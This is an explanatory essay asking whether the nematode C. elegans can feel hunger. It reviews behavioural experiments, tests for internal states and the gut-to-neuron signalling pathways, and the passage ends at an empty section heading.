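# Awareness in very simple animals: whether C. elegans can feel hungry, and how to judge

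## What it would mean for a worm to be aware of its hunger

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about one millimetre long that feeds on bacteria. Biologists have studied it for decades, partly because it is transparent and has very few cells. The adult has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human, and anatomists have traced nearly all the connections between them. That makes the species a useful test case for asking which animals have experiences and how anyone could tell. Hunger is a good state to ask about because unfed worms behave differently from fed ones in ways observers can count, and biologists can follow much of the mechanism from the gut to the muscles.

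Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, put worms on a plate with a strip of copper sulphate across it, which is toxic to worms and normally makes them turn back. They placed a drop of diacetyl, a food-related odour that attracts worms, on the far side. About 20 per cent of fed worms crossed. Worms crossed more often after two hours without food, and the effect was largest at three hours. Three hours back on food restored their usual caution. Price, Braco and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior*, used a ring of concentrated fructose instead of copper, and more worms left the ring after only 30 minutes without food.

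The obvious explanation is that the unfed worms cross because they are hungry. But "it is hungry" can carry at least four claims:

1. Shortage: the worm's body is short of food.
2. Detection: some signal inside the worm tracks the shortage.
3. Modulation: that signal changes how the worm responds in many different situations.
4. Feeling: the worm experiences the shortage.

A car with a nearly empty tank and no fuel gauge has only a shortage, and it runs normally until it stops. A fuel gauge adds detection, because its reading depends on how much fuel is left, but the car drives no differently. If engineers connect the gauge to the car's other systems, so that a low reading caps the speed, switches off the air conditioning and reroutes the car past filling stations, they add modulation. The car now has a simple internal state, meaning a lasting condition that changes how it responds to the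 same input. Few people would conclude that the car minds being low on fuel.

A person who has missed lunch ordinarily feels hungry, but people can also act without awareness or be aware without showing it. The philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir points out in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026) that a sleepwalker can unlock doors and make a snack without being aware of it. He also describes Kate Bainbridge, a 26-year-old whom doctors diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state after a viral infection inflamed her brain. She later recovered enough to use a keyboard, and reported that she had been aware, frightened and uncomfortable for much of the time. Her report eventually showed that the diagnosis was wrong, but a worm can never give such a report.

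### Which claim is in dispute

Shortage and detection can come apart in the worm as they do in a car with a faulty gauge. Matty and colleagues stained the worms' fat with a dye and found no change after three hours without food, when the worms were already crossing the copper readily; the stores had visibly shrunk only by six hours. So the behaviour follows some signal that food is missing, and the signal arrives before any loss of fat that the dye can reveal. The gauge can also stick on full. Unfed worms that receive the chemical serotonin, which certain neurons release when the worm feeds, react to a repellent odour much as fed worms do, according to Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*

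There is also plenty of evidence for modulation, at least in outline. Unfed worms hold on to their eggs, become unlikely to mate, search for food differently and change their responses to temperature, carbon dioxide, salt and the chemical signals of other worms. Worms raised at 15°C normally crawl towards the cool end of a temperature gradient, and worms raised at 25°C towards the warm end. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* (2020) reports that three hours without food disrupted both habits.

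Researchers disagree about whether the worm can feel anything. Their views on animals in general vary widely. Weir places the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls at one end, since he attributes sentience only to creatures with distinctively primate brain mechanisms, and the psychologist Arthur Reber at the other, since he thinks even bacteria may be sentient. Most scientists accept that mammals, birds and octopuses are sentient and reject the idea that single cells are, but the worm's status is disputed. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2020 that its nervous system is too simple for consciousness. In *The Conscious Nematode*, Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) think that earlier theorists dismissed the worm too quickly, when little was known about its abilities.

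The open question is whether being an unfed worm feels like something, which is much more basic than whether the worm could report its hunger or reflect on it. Becerra and colleagues explain that a pain is reflectively conscious only if its owner has a further mental state about the pain. A toddler can be hungry without having a further mental state about the hunger, and no one in the debate claims that worms have such states.

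### Experience, valence and the detection of harm

Philosophers say a creature has subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Being awake or dreaming feels like something, but being a stone presumably does not.

Sentience, a narrower term, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and the goodness or badness of an experience is its valence. Weir's example of an experience with little valence is the sight of a brick wall. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, have speculated that some ancient animals had experience with no valence at all, a meaningless "white-noise sensation". Hunger as people know it is unpleasant, so a worm that felt hungry in anything like the human sense would be sentient. A worm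 with only white-noise sensation would have experience without feeling hungry. Biologists also use "valence" for stimuli. Copper has negative valence for a worm because the worm moves away from it, but this doesn't imply that the worm feels anything.

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, whether or not any pain comes with it. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed the term in the 1900s. He avoided "pain-nerves" because the nerves in question also drive reflexes in which no one can show that sensation plays a part. *Physiologic Measures of Animal Stress during Transitional States of Consciousness* includes a definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain that also distinguishes activity in the pathways that carry harmful stimuli from pain, which is always a psychological state. Hunger research could use a similar term, because a signal that food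 is missing relates to felt hunger roughly as nociception relates to pain.

The separation affects what counts as evidence. Weir discusses the rat grimace scale, which researchers use to score a rat's pain from its squint, cheeks, ears and whiskers. If rats can feel pain, the scale works well for identifying which rats are in pain now. It is poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all, since the grimace is a reflex that a rat without any feeling would also produce. Food-seeking has the same limitation as evidence of hunger. When a person goes to the fridge for food, we can reasonably infer that they feel hungry, but the inference depends on already knowing that people can feel hunger, and we don't know that about worms.

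### Why flexible behaviour is not enough

Simple behaviour may be mere reflex, but varied, well-judged behaviour can seem to require a mind. Charles Darwin argued this way about earthworms in *The Formation of Vegetable Mould* (1881). Earthworms are annelids, not nematodes, and are far larger than *C. elegans*. Darwin shone lamps and candles on worms at the mouths of their burrows. Usually they did not react at first, but perhaps one time in twelve a worm shot into its burrow at once. When he concentrated candlelight on the front end with a lens, most worms withdrew immediately, but worms that were busy eating or dragging leaves ignored even this light. He reasoned that an automaton would react the same way each time, and that in higher animals we attribute such lapses to absorbed attention, and "attention implies the presence of a mind".

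Darwin also studied how worms plug their burrows. He and others pulled out 227 withered leaves and found that the worms had drawn in 80 per cent by the tip, which is usually the easier way. He then scattered narrow triangles of paper, which no instinct could have prepared the worms to handle. Of the 303 that they took, they dragged 62 per cent in by the sharp end and 23 per cent by the base. Darwin concluded that worms had some intelligence. He doubted that an injured worm suffers as much as its writhing suggests, but judged from their eagerness for certain foods that worms "must enjoy the pleasure of eating". He gave very little argument for this inference from hungry behaviour to felt hunger.

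Sherrington's experiments weaken it. He worked with "spinal" dogs, whose spinal cords he had cut so that the brain no longer controlled the hind legs. Their reflexes were less crude than the usual textbook picture suggests, in which a fixed pathway from sense organ to muscle produces the response. A needle-prick to the sole of the foot made the leg draw up, while harmless pressure on the same skin made it straighten. When the leg drew up, the opposite hind leg began to step, as if to run off. Rubbing the shoulder set a hind leg scratching in rhythm while the other three legs braced the body. When Sherrington provoked scratching and withdrawal together, either could displace the other, depending on which stimulus was stronger. Responses to the same stimulus also varied from one trial to the next, which he put down largely to changes that the nervous system's own activity leaves behind. The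 spinal cord below the cut could therefore coordinate several joints, produce responses that suited the circumstances, and settle on one action when two competed, all without the brain's control.

Neither complexity nor variation shows that an animal has a mind, so Darwin's lamp experiment is much weaker evidence for one. An earthworm may ignore light while eating because its feeding circuits suppress its withdrawal circuits. A similar explanation may apply to a hungry nematode that crosses a copper strip.

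This argument has two limits. First, it assumes that the severed cord feels nothing. Sherrington granted that nobody could prove or disprove this. Zalucki and colleagues treat it as settled, partly because electrical stimulation of the cortex can give a paralysed person a sense of body position without any help from the cord. The feeling therefore does not require the cord. Hardly anyone believes that the cord has a separate experience of its own, but this result does not strictly exclude one. Second, Sherrington identified reflexes by a surgical test that has no clear equivalent in a worm, which has no cerebrum to disconnect. His experiments on dogs show that flexible behaviour can occur without feeling, but they leave open whether a worm's does, because a reflex can also accompany an experience. A person who snatches a hand from a hot pan, for example, usually feels the burn as well.

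### The animal

A better answer has to come from the worm's nervous system. According to WormAtlas' *Nervous System*, 282 of the 302 neurons in the adult hermaphrodite (the species also has males) belong to the main nervous system and 20 to a small separate one in the pharynx, the muscular tube that takes in food, with a single pair of neurons linking the two. Neurons make up nearly a third of the animal's 959 cells. The closest thing it has to a brain is the nerve ring and the clusters next to it, about 180 neurons wrapped around the pharynx in the head.

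Zalucki and colleagues count 85 sensory neurons, which respond to chemicals, touch, temperature, light and sound, and 81 interneurons, which connect sensory neurons to motor neurons or to one another. Motor neurons, which drive the muscles, make up roughly another third of the nervous system. Signals typically pass through three layers of interneurons, although many skip layers or travel backwards. The last layer consists of command interneurons. Activity in one pair, AVB, drives the worm forwards, and activity in another, AVA, drives it backwards.

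The worm has few moves. It crawls forward in a wave-like run, it reverses, and it makes a sharp bend called an omega turn because the body briefly looks like the Greek letter Ω. A reversal followed by an omega turn points the worm in a new direction. A worm climbs an odour gradient partly by changing how often it does this and partly by bending its runs gradually towards the source. With so few moves, hunger has to show mostly in their timing and frequency, so experimenters measure how long a worm keeps crawling into a repellent before it backs off, how often it turns, and which side of a barrier it ends up on.

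White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the wiring map in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 340-page paper also known as "The Mind of a Worm". They cut worms into several thousand extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre by hand from picture to picture. In *The beginning of connectomics*, Emmons (2015) describes the result as the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next.

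The map has known weaknesses. Where a slice was damaged or unclear, the group filled the gap from another worm, and OpenWorm's *White et al. 1986* lists the risk that a human tracer following a long featureless bundle mistakenly switched from one fibre to its neighbour. Later maps also show that worms differ. Zalucki and colleagues report about 800 connections that appear in every adult and about as many, mostly weak, that vary from animal to animal. More important for hunger, a worm can go from cautious to bold and back within a few hours, and a fixed wiring diagram alone cannot explain the change. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to simulate the animal in a computer for some 15 years and has not finished.

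### How biologists test what a neuron does

Experimenters find out which neurons matter for a behaviour by interfering with them. If the behaviour disappears when they kill a neuron with a laser or silence it, the neuron is necessary for that behaviour. If the behaviour appears when they activate the neuron artificially, the neuron is sufficient, at least in the conditions of the test. Researchers usually control neurons with optogenetics, which means altering the worm's genes so that a chosen neuron makes a light-sensitive channel and light can turn the neuron on or off.

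The ASH sensory neurons show why both tests are needed. When experimenters destroy them, both fed and hungry worms stop responding to dilute octanol, a repellent odour, so ASH is necessary for the avoidance. When experimenters activate ASH with light, worms back away, so ASH seems sufficient to trigger the retreat. But fed and hungry worms respond alike to the light, whereas hungry worms take longer than fed ones to retreat from real octanol. ASH alone therefore cannot account for hunger's effect on the retreat, and some other part of the system must carry that information.

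Both tests can mislead. A neuron may contribute to a behaviour and still fail the test of necessity because another pathway takes over. For example, worms that lack the RIM interneurons can still make long reversals. Activating a neuron with light bypasses whatever would normally activate it, so the test does not show which cells upstream normally do so. Calcium imaging fills part of this gap. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly as calcium inside the cell rises, which happens when the neuron is active. They can then watch which cells respond to food or a repellent, and in what order.

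All three methods give direct evidence about detection and modulation, since those are claims about signals and responses. Concluding that a worm feels hunger requires a further premise. Zalucki and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that experience makes a worm weigh food against a bad smell. If so, the neurons that are necessary and sufficient for the weighing must produce the experience. Someone who thinks the weighing happens without experience can accept every ablation result and still reject the assumption.

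## Checking that there is an internal state and not only a reflex

When an unfed worm crosses a copper strip, its overall condition may differ from that of a fed worm, or going without food may have weakened only its reflex to retreat from copper. Biologists can test which is true without first deciding whether the worm feels anything.

Most of the tests for an internal state come from research on emotion in animals. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define an emotion as a state of the central nervous system that particular stimuli trigger and that causes behaviour, bodily changes and, in people, feelings. They treat the feeling as one possible effect of the emotion, whereas many psychologists count it as part of the emotion. This lets a biologist look for the state in a fly or a worm without deciding whether the animal feels anything. They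 describe several properties that such states share across species and explain how these differ from simple reflexes. Hunger fits their scheme, and they note that some researchers call it a "homeostatic emotion", one that helps keep the body in balance.

### Five tests

The simplest test is to give the same stimulus twice. If the response differs, the pathway from sense organ to muscle does not have a fixed output. *Targeted thermal stimulation and high-content phenotyping* reports that the way a worm escapes from harmful heat depends on what it was doing at the time and on the temperature at which it grew up. In *Neuronal dynamics underlying behavioral response variability during sensorimotor transformation*, Zimmer exposed worms to 21 per cent oxygen, which they avoid. In about 60 per cent of trials the worm briefly crawled backwards, and in the rest it ran forwards. Such variation could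 come from a hidden state or from chance, so it is evidence of a state only when something about the worm's condition predicts the response. Time without food does predict how many worms will cross the copper.

A state should also outlast its cause. After a fright, a person's heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes, whereas a pathway that only relays a stimulus stops responding when the stimulus ends. It can be hard to be sure that the cause has gone. In *Pathogen infection induces sickness behaviors through neuromodulators linked to stress and satiety* (2025), Pradhan, Madan and colleagues kept worms for 20 hours on a bacterium that infects the gut. The worms fed slowly, and still did so an hour after being moved to harmless bacteria. But they were still infected, so this doesn't show that their nervous systems had maintained a state after its cause was gone. Hunger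 raises the same problem, because an unfed worm stays short of food until it eats. So we would need to measure how long the worm's boldness lasts once food is back.

Next, the effect should grow with the cause. This rules out an all-or-nothing trigger, but it is weak evidence on its own, because many reflexes also get stronger with the stimulus. Anderson and Adolphs describe stronger evidence, where the behaviour changes in kind as the cause intensifies. A prey animal freezes when a predator is at a distance and flees when it comes close. As a threat grows, an octopus first relies on camouflage, then squirts ink and jets away.

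Breadth is harder to explain as a reflex. Anderson and Adolphs expect many different stimuli to be able to produce the same state, and the state to affect many different behaviours. In one of their examples, researchers shook honeybees vigorously and then offered them an ambiguous odour. The shaken bees were more likely to treat it as a sign of something bad. Shaking has nothing to do with smell, so it must have changed something inside the bees that then affected their response to the odour. Researchers have found similar effects in flies after a dark shadow passes overhead, and Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) treats the combination of persistence, grading and breadth as enough to distinguish the fly's state from a simple reflex. The worm's hunger fits this criterion well, since it alters egg-laying, mating, search and the response to temperature. Still, a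 shortage of food might affect each of these behaviours separately, with no common state in between.

To deal with that possibility, researchers have to intervene. Anderson and Adolphs use the daily clock in fruit flies as their model. When geneticists altered a component of the clock, the timing of many processes shifted together, but when they altered something the clock drives, only that process changed. By the same reasoning, if manipulating a few neurons shifts several hunger behaviours at once, those neurons are probably part of a shared state. Anderson and Adolphs call this the "acid test".

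Experimenters can already put worms into a state this way. A worm on food alternates between roaming widely and dwelling in one place, and according to Neuroscience News' *Feast or Forage*, activating a neuron called NSM with light makes it dwell. Disabling a neuron may remove only part of a state. Pradhan and colleagues tested 17 mutant strains and found only one that kept feeding normally when infected. Those worms lacked a working ALA neuron, which normally puts stressed worms to sleep. But they left the patch of harmful bacteria as readily as other infected worms, so ALA is responsible for only some of the behaviours that change when a worm is sick.

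### Flight after an electric shock

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) studied how worms respond to alternating current and found, unexpectedly, that the response outlasted the shock. They let worms settle on a small patch of food between two copper plates and passed the current through the agar. At 30 volts the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres a second to between 0.2 and 0.3. After a shock of only five seconds, they kept moving fast for about a minute and a half.

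The group tested several more ordinary explanations. Heat did not seem to cause the response, since the agar did not warm measurably during a five-second shock and mutants that cannot sense temperature responded normally. Muscle fatigue could explain why the worms slowed after about five minutes of continuous shock, but worms that received five 30-second shocks with rests in between kept responding for much longer. The worms also ran just as fast on a plate covered with food, which suggests they had not sped up merely because they had left the food, as worms normally do.

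The neurons themselves seem to set how long the response lasts. Mutants that cannot process neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, kept running well after normal worms had slowed down. Mutants that cannot make serotonin or dopamine behaved almost normally, although worms need both chemicals to adjust their speed to how well fed they are. The state that follows a shock therefore appears to depend on different mechanisms from hunger.

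Tee and colleagues compared their results with Anderson and Adolphs' list of properties and concluded that the response is persistent, graded and negative in valence, and may be a form of emotion similar to fear. The evidence for persistence is good. The response is graded over only part of the range. The after-effect generally lasted longer at 75 volts than at 30, but the worms did not speed up at all during or after a full minute at 75 volts. The evidence for breadth is thin because it rests on the worms ignoring food while they run, which could mean that a shared state has overridden food or that the circuit for running has blocked one input. In *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026), a protocol from the same laboratory, Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly measures speed and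 may miss changes in posture, turning or direction.

### Unpleasant events that add up

*Deconstructing a behavioral state* (Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint, gives stronger evidence of breadth. It found that the effects of repeated aversive stimuli build up over minutes into a graded state with several parts. For instance, the worms move at a different speed and react more strongly to the next unpleasant stimulus. The group imaged activity across the worm's brain and identified a set of neurons that add up aversive input, some over seconds and others over minutes. Interfering with these neurons disrupted the state.

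The worm seems to pass all five tests, but the last result is more complicated than the clock in the fly. Different neurons control different parts of the state, and none of them tracks the state as a whole. They work in parallel, keep themselves active by different mechanisms and release different transmitters. One could reasonably say that the worm has several separate after-effects with a common cause, and that "the state" is a convenient name for the collection. Anderson and Adolphs allowed for this in 2014, when they suggested that evolution may have assembled such states from existing modules.

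C. elegans could have an internal state without a master gauge, because several neurons can maintain a lasting condition together. The lack of a master gauge does matter to whether the worm feels anything, because if hunger or distress is one unified experience, the worm has no single place where its parts come together.

### Two ways of steering

Both of these states follow events that a worm benefits from avoiding. Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025), in *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, found much briefer states in worms that were only navigating up or down a salt or odour gradient. The gaps between the worms' turns came in two typical lengths. If a worm's chance of turning were constant, the gaps would follow a single exponential curve, with longer gaps steadily rarer, but fitting the real gaps took two such curves.

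The group then fitted statistical models to the worms' tracks and checked how well each one predicted tracks left out of the fitting. A model with two states did far better than a model with none, and adding a third or fourth state brought no significant gain. In one state, which lasts 4.6 seconds on average, the worm turns sharply and often, and even more often when the attractive chemical is getting weaker. In the other, which lasts 8.1 seconds on average, it mostly runs and steers gently, and the same drop in concentration has little effect on its turning. The worm's response to the same stimulus therefore depends on its state.

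Chen and colleagues also used light to activate AWC, a sensory neuron that normally becomes active when an attractive odour fades, and this made worms more likely to enter the turning state. Disabling any one of three interneurons that receive signals from AWC changed how fast the worms moved or how much they turned, but left the rules for switching between states mostly intact. The state is therefore probably held elsewhere, or spread over several cells. No one has yet found where, and the evidence for two states is still largely that a model with two states fits the data best.

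### A switch that chance can produce

When experimenters take a worm off food, it turns often at first and so searches the area where the food was. Later it turns rarely and travels further. Many worms seem to change abruptly from local to wide search, and some researchers have proposed that the worm gathers evidence that the food has gone and then decides to leave. How well the abrupt change supports this proposal depends heavily on which models one compares.

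In *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Margolis and Gordus (2025) reanalysed recordings of 1,631 worms that López-Cruz and colleagues had published in 2019. The original group had judged by eye that about half the worms made a single clear switch. Margolis and Gordus measured how sharply each worm's turning rate changed and found a continuous spread, with no gap between worms that switched and worms that didn't.

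They proposed that every worm turns at random, at a rate that falls smoothly. Fitted to the average of the recordings, the rate in turns per minute, *t* minutes after the worm leaves food, is

r(t) = 1.49 · e^(−0.11t) + 0.194

The turning rate falls smoothly. At the start the exponential term equals 1, so the rate is 1.49 + 0.194, or about 1.68 turns a minute. After 10 minutes the exponential term has fallen to 0.33, so the fading part contributes 0.50 and the total rate is 0.69. At 40 minutes the fading part is only about 0.02 and the rate is 0.21, close to its floor of 0.194.

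Individual worms can still appear to change behaviour suddenly, because turns are random events and random events bunch. Between minutes 15 and 20, the rate adds up to an average of about 2.07 turns. If each turn is independent of the last, the chance that a worm makes none is e^(−2.07), or 13 per cent, and the chance that it makes four or more is about 16 per cent. An observer would say that a worm with no turns had given up local search by minute 15 and that a worm with four or more was still searching, though both were following the same rule. Margolis and Gordus found that sudden changes appear even in simulations where the rate never falls.

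The usual method of finding a switch makes this worse. It fits two straight lines to the running total of a worm's turns and puts the switch where they meet. Because it always fits two lines, it returns a switching time for every worm, including those that never switched.

Margolis and Gordus simulated 1,631 worms, giving each a starting rate drawn from the real ones, and put them through the same procedure. The simulated worms produced a similar mix of abrupt, gradual and absent changes. The real changes came slightly earlier, possibly because the real worms shared plates and turned when they crossed each other's chemical trails. A second version of the simulation, in which each worm drops from the high rate to the low one in a single step at a random moment, matched the recordings equally well on average. But its individual worms fell into two distinct groups, and the real worms did not.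 This is evidence against a single sharp switch in every worm, though some worms may still switch. Margolis and Gordus present their model as the simple explanation that any theory of decisions has to improve on.

This criticism applies less to Chen and colleagues' result than to the foraging switch, because they tested their two states against a model without any. But most of the alternatives they compared had either no states or a fixed number of separate ones, so a hidden signal that varies smoothly over seconds is still possible.

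### Whether a fading signal counts as a state

In Margolis and Gordus's model, the rate falls because a quantity, M, decays. They say that the model does not depend on behavioural states, yet their derivation refers to "the state M". The two statements are compatible if a behavioural state means a distinct mode with a boundary, such as "searching locally". An internal state in the sense used here has to last and to change how the animal responds to the same conditions, but it does not need a boundary.

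M does both. It halves about every six minutes with the fitted constant, or about every ten with the slower constant, 0.07, that Margolis and Gordus use in their discussion. Two minutes after leaving food, a worm turns about 1.4 times a minute, and after 30 minutes about 0.25 times, though the bare agar under it is the same. M also seems to be graded, since worms that came from denser food turned more at first. Experimenters can also interfere with the process. López-Cruz and colleagues found that silencing either of two types of neuron, AIA or ADE, brought the frequent turning back.

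So M is an internal state, but the recordings tie it to a single behaviour, and nobody has shown that it affects others. Margolis and Gordus suspect that M combines several fading processes, including declining activity in sensory neurons and declining sensitivity of AIA and ADE to signals from those neurons. They interpret M as a memory of the last food. It is a poor candidate for hunger because it largely fades within half an hour, while the willingness to cross copper was still rising at three hours. A worm that has just left food may search differently because its memory of the food is fading, before it is hungry in any useful sense.

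### From a state to a feeling

The shock experiments show how easily descriptions can go beyond what the tests show, because the wording changed while the worms' behaviour stayed the same. The 2021 preprint was titled *Electric shock causes a fear-like persistent behavioral response*. The journal version two years later replaced "fear-like" with "fleeing-like". Kimura and Tee (2024) returned to "fear", but in quotation marks, in *Persistent “Fear”-like Response Induced by Electric Shock in Worms*, and the 2026 protocol refers only to persistent locomotion. Nagoya City University's press release, *Electric shock revealed that worms may have "emotions"*, made the strongest claim.

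Researchers often add "-like" to a term to show that they are taking no position on experience, as *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux prefers not to use "emotion" for other animals and writes of "survival circuits" instead. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, most researchers now accept that animals have emotions in the sense of adaptive bodily reactions, and mainly disagree about feelings. Anderson and Adolphs leave that disagreement open. Their definition, quoted in *Animal emotion*, says that an emotion gives rise to "physiological, behavioural, cognitive (& subjective) responses", with the subjective part in brackets because some animals may not have it.

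The fly's daily clock, Anderson and Adolphs's own model case, shows why the question of feeling has to be kept separate. The clock keeps running without a prompt, affects many processes at once and shifts all of them when geneticists alter it, yet hardly anyone thinks it is an experience. Anderson and Adolphs also cite evidence that people can have emotions they are unaware of. Someone who believes that worms feel hunger can reply that feelings are built from states of this kind, a view held by several of the researchers Anderson and Adolphs cite. If the worm's hunger had turned out to be a single weakened reflex, a feeling of hunger would have had little to be about.

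## Tracing how hunger reaches the worm's nervous system and changes what it does

Hunger changes many of the worm's behaviours. Either many circuits respond to one signal, or several signals change when food runs out. To find out which, biologists pick a behaviour that hunger alters and trace the cause back towards the gut. Most use a barrier test, in which a worm must cross something harmful to reach the smell of food. The barrier can be the copper strip or a ring of concentrated fructose or glycerol.

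### A ring of sugar

Concentrated fructose draws water out of a worm and can kill it. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) drew a fructose ring one centimetre across on a plate without food and put two small drops of diacetyl outside it. They placed ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left after 15 minutes.

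At a sugar concentration of 2 molar (2 M, about 360 grams per litre), roughly 30 per cent of fed worms left the ring even with nothing to smell outside. With diacetyl there, 80 per cent left. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor did not show this increase, so the smell caused it. A 3 M ring held almost all the fed worms, with or without the smell, so the group used it to measure the effect of hunger. Fifteen minutes without food made no difference. After an hour about half the worms left, and after five hours still more did.

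The sensory neuron AWA detects the smell of diacetyl, and another, ASH, detects the concentrated sugar. AWA's activity quiets the interneuron RIM, and ASH's activity excites it. When RIM is active, it releases tyramine, a neuromodulator. RIM has no synapses onto ASH, but its tyramine still reaches ASH, binds to the receptor TYRA-2, and makes ASH respond more strongly to the sugar. ASH then excites RIM further. This feedback loop builds up over minutes and keeps a fed worm inside the ring.

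Mutants without tyramine or without TYRA-2 readily left the 3 M ring even though they were fed. When there was no smell outside, they stayed inside, as normal worms do. The loop therefore matters mainly when the worm faces a danger and an attraction together.

Hunger seems to weaken the loop by quieting RIM. When Ghosh and colleagues added tyramine to the plate, worms that had gone an hour without food stayed inside the ring like fed ones. They also silenced RIM in fed worms by adding a channel that shuts the neuron down in the presence of histamine, which worms do not use as a transmitter. About half of these worms left the ring. Silencing RIM in worms that had gone an hour without food had no further effect. If hunger worked by some separate means, silencing RIM should have made more of the hungry worms leave, so the loop appears to account for all of the change at one hour.

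It does not explain what happens later. Mutants without TYRA-2 left the ring more often after five hours without food, so another pathway was also acting by then. The group also simulated a worm with a handful of neurons and adjusted it until it matched the behaviour of fed worms. They then inhibited RIM just enough for half the simulated worms to leave. Although they chose the inhibition to produce that result, it also changed the behaviour of simulated mutants, and of worms with no smell to follow, in the same directions as in the real experiments. How a lack of food quiets RIM is still unknown.

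### Signals from the gut

Matty and colleagues tested which part of going without food makes worms more willing to cross copper. They left some unfed worms among gel beads, which feel somewhat like a lawn of bacteria, and others under a lid that carried live bacteria they could smell. Both groups became as willing to cross as other unfed worms, so the cause seems to be the lack of food in the gut rather than the loss of its feel or smell.

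Matty and colleagues found two proteins in the worm's 20 gut cells, MML-1 and HLH-30, that control which genes are active and that move in or out of the nucleus within hours of the food running out. Mutants that lacked either protein did not become bolder when unfed. Nor did mutants without INS-31, one of about 40 insulin-like peptides that the worm's cells release as signals. Putting the *ins-31* gene back into the gut restored the effect, but putting it back into neurons did not. The effect also depended on neurons having DAF-2, the receptor that insulin-like peptides act on.

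In these tests, hunger reduced the worms' response to copper more than it increased their attraction to the smell of diacetyl. Unfed worms crossed copper more often even with no diacetyl on the plate, and they were generally no more attracted to diacetyl than fed worms were. In the same layout, hunger did not make them cross salt or quinine, and it made them cross fructose at only one intermediate concentration. But Ghosh and colleagues' worms did leave fructose rings, so the result must depend partly on the set-up.

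### From an energy sensor to a new smell receptor

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, have traced the most complete route from gut to behaviour. They used a glycerol ring, which is harmful for the same reason as the sugar, and tried several concentrations and lengths of fasting. Hunger raised crossing at all the concentrations they tried, most clearly after six hours at 3 M, so they used those conditions for the rest of their experiments. The route they propose has six steps:

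1. The gut cells run low on energy, which activates an enzyme called AAK-2. This is the worm's version of AMPK, an energy sensor found in many animals. AAK-2 activates DAF-16, a protein that controls genes.
2. DAF-16 causes the gut cells to make more of an insulin-like peptide called INS-37, which they release.
3. INS-37 acts on DAF-2 receptors on ADF, a pair of sensory neurons that make serotonin.
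4. ADF has DAF-16 too, and there it normally keeps the gene for a smell receptor, SRI-36, switched off. The signal from INS-37 lifts this block, and ADF begins to make the receptor.
5. In a fed worm, ADF responds to diacetyl only when AWA passes the signal on. With SRI-36 it detects diacetyl directly, and it releases a moderate amount of serotonin.
6. The serotonin quiets AIB, an interneuron that promotes retreat, and excites AUA, which holds retreat back. More worms cross the ring.

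The evidence for the receptor is strong. When the group linked the *sri-36* gene to a glowing protein, fed worms did not glow, but the ADF neurons of fasting worms glowed brightly. Fasting worms without the gene crossed less, and restoring it in ADF alone corrected this. To check that SRI-36 detects diacetyl, the group put it into the ASH neurons, which trigger retreat and do not normally respond to diacetyl. ASH then responded to the smell, and worms without working AWA neurons avoided it.

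The evidence also supports the earlier steps. Disabling AAK-2 or DAF-16 in the gut reduced crossing, and disabling both reduced it no further, as expected if they belong to the same pathway. The tool used to disable them can sometimes spread to other tissues, so the group repeated the gut experiments in a strain that blocks the spread. However, the people running the tests knew which worms were which. More importantly, fasting still made worms somewhat bolder when the group blocked serotonin production, ADF's activity or SRI-36, so this route is only one of several.

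### How infection cancels the effect

Lei and colleagues fed worms for four hours on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that colonises the gut and makes them ill, and then fasted them. These worms crossed the ring no more often than well-fed ones. They moved normally, and when the plate had only the ring or only the smell, they behaved like other fasting worms. Dead *P. aeruginosa*, its smell and the fluid it had grown in had no effect, and neither did two other disease-causing species.

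Infection activates an immune pathway in the gut, which makes gut cells release a different peptide, INS-7. INS-7 acts on the same DAF-2 receptors on ADF and makes the neuron produce even more SRI-36. With the extra SRI-36, ADF responds so strongly to diacetyl that it releases a large amount of serotonin, which mainly affects a different receptor, MOD-1, on the interneurons AIA and AIY. These interneurons normally promote approach, but the serotonin quiets them, so the worms stay inside the ring instead of becoming bolder.

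If this account is right, changing the amount of receptor should be enough to switch the behaviour without any infection. The group restored the gene in mutants lacking SRI-36, at either a low dose or one 15 times higher. After fasting, the low-dose worms crossed as normal fasting worms do. The high-dose worms released about as much serotonin as infected worms, and fewer of them crossed. Activating ADF with a drug also reduced crossing in fasting worms, and higher doses reduced it more. Partly silencing ADF in infected worms increased crossing, but silencing it further made crossing fall again.

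The two laboratories' accounts don't fully agree. Matty and colleagues' worms needed INS-31 to become bolder, but mutants lacking INS-37 or DAF-16 behaved normally. The DAF-16 result may not be a real conflict, because the mutants lack the protein everywhere, and in Lei and colleagues' account it has opposite effects in the gut and in ADF. The INS-37 result is harder to reconcile. The tests used different barriers and lengths of fasting, so hunger may change a worm's response to copper after three hours of fasting and to glycerol after six through different peptides. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same mutants.

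### Heat, temperature and learning

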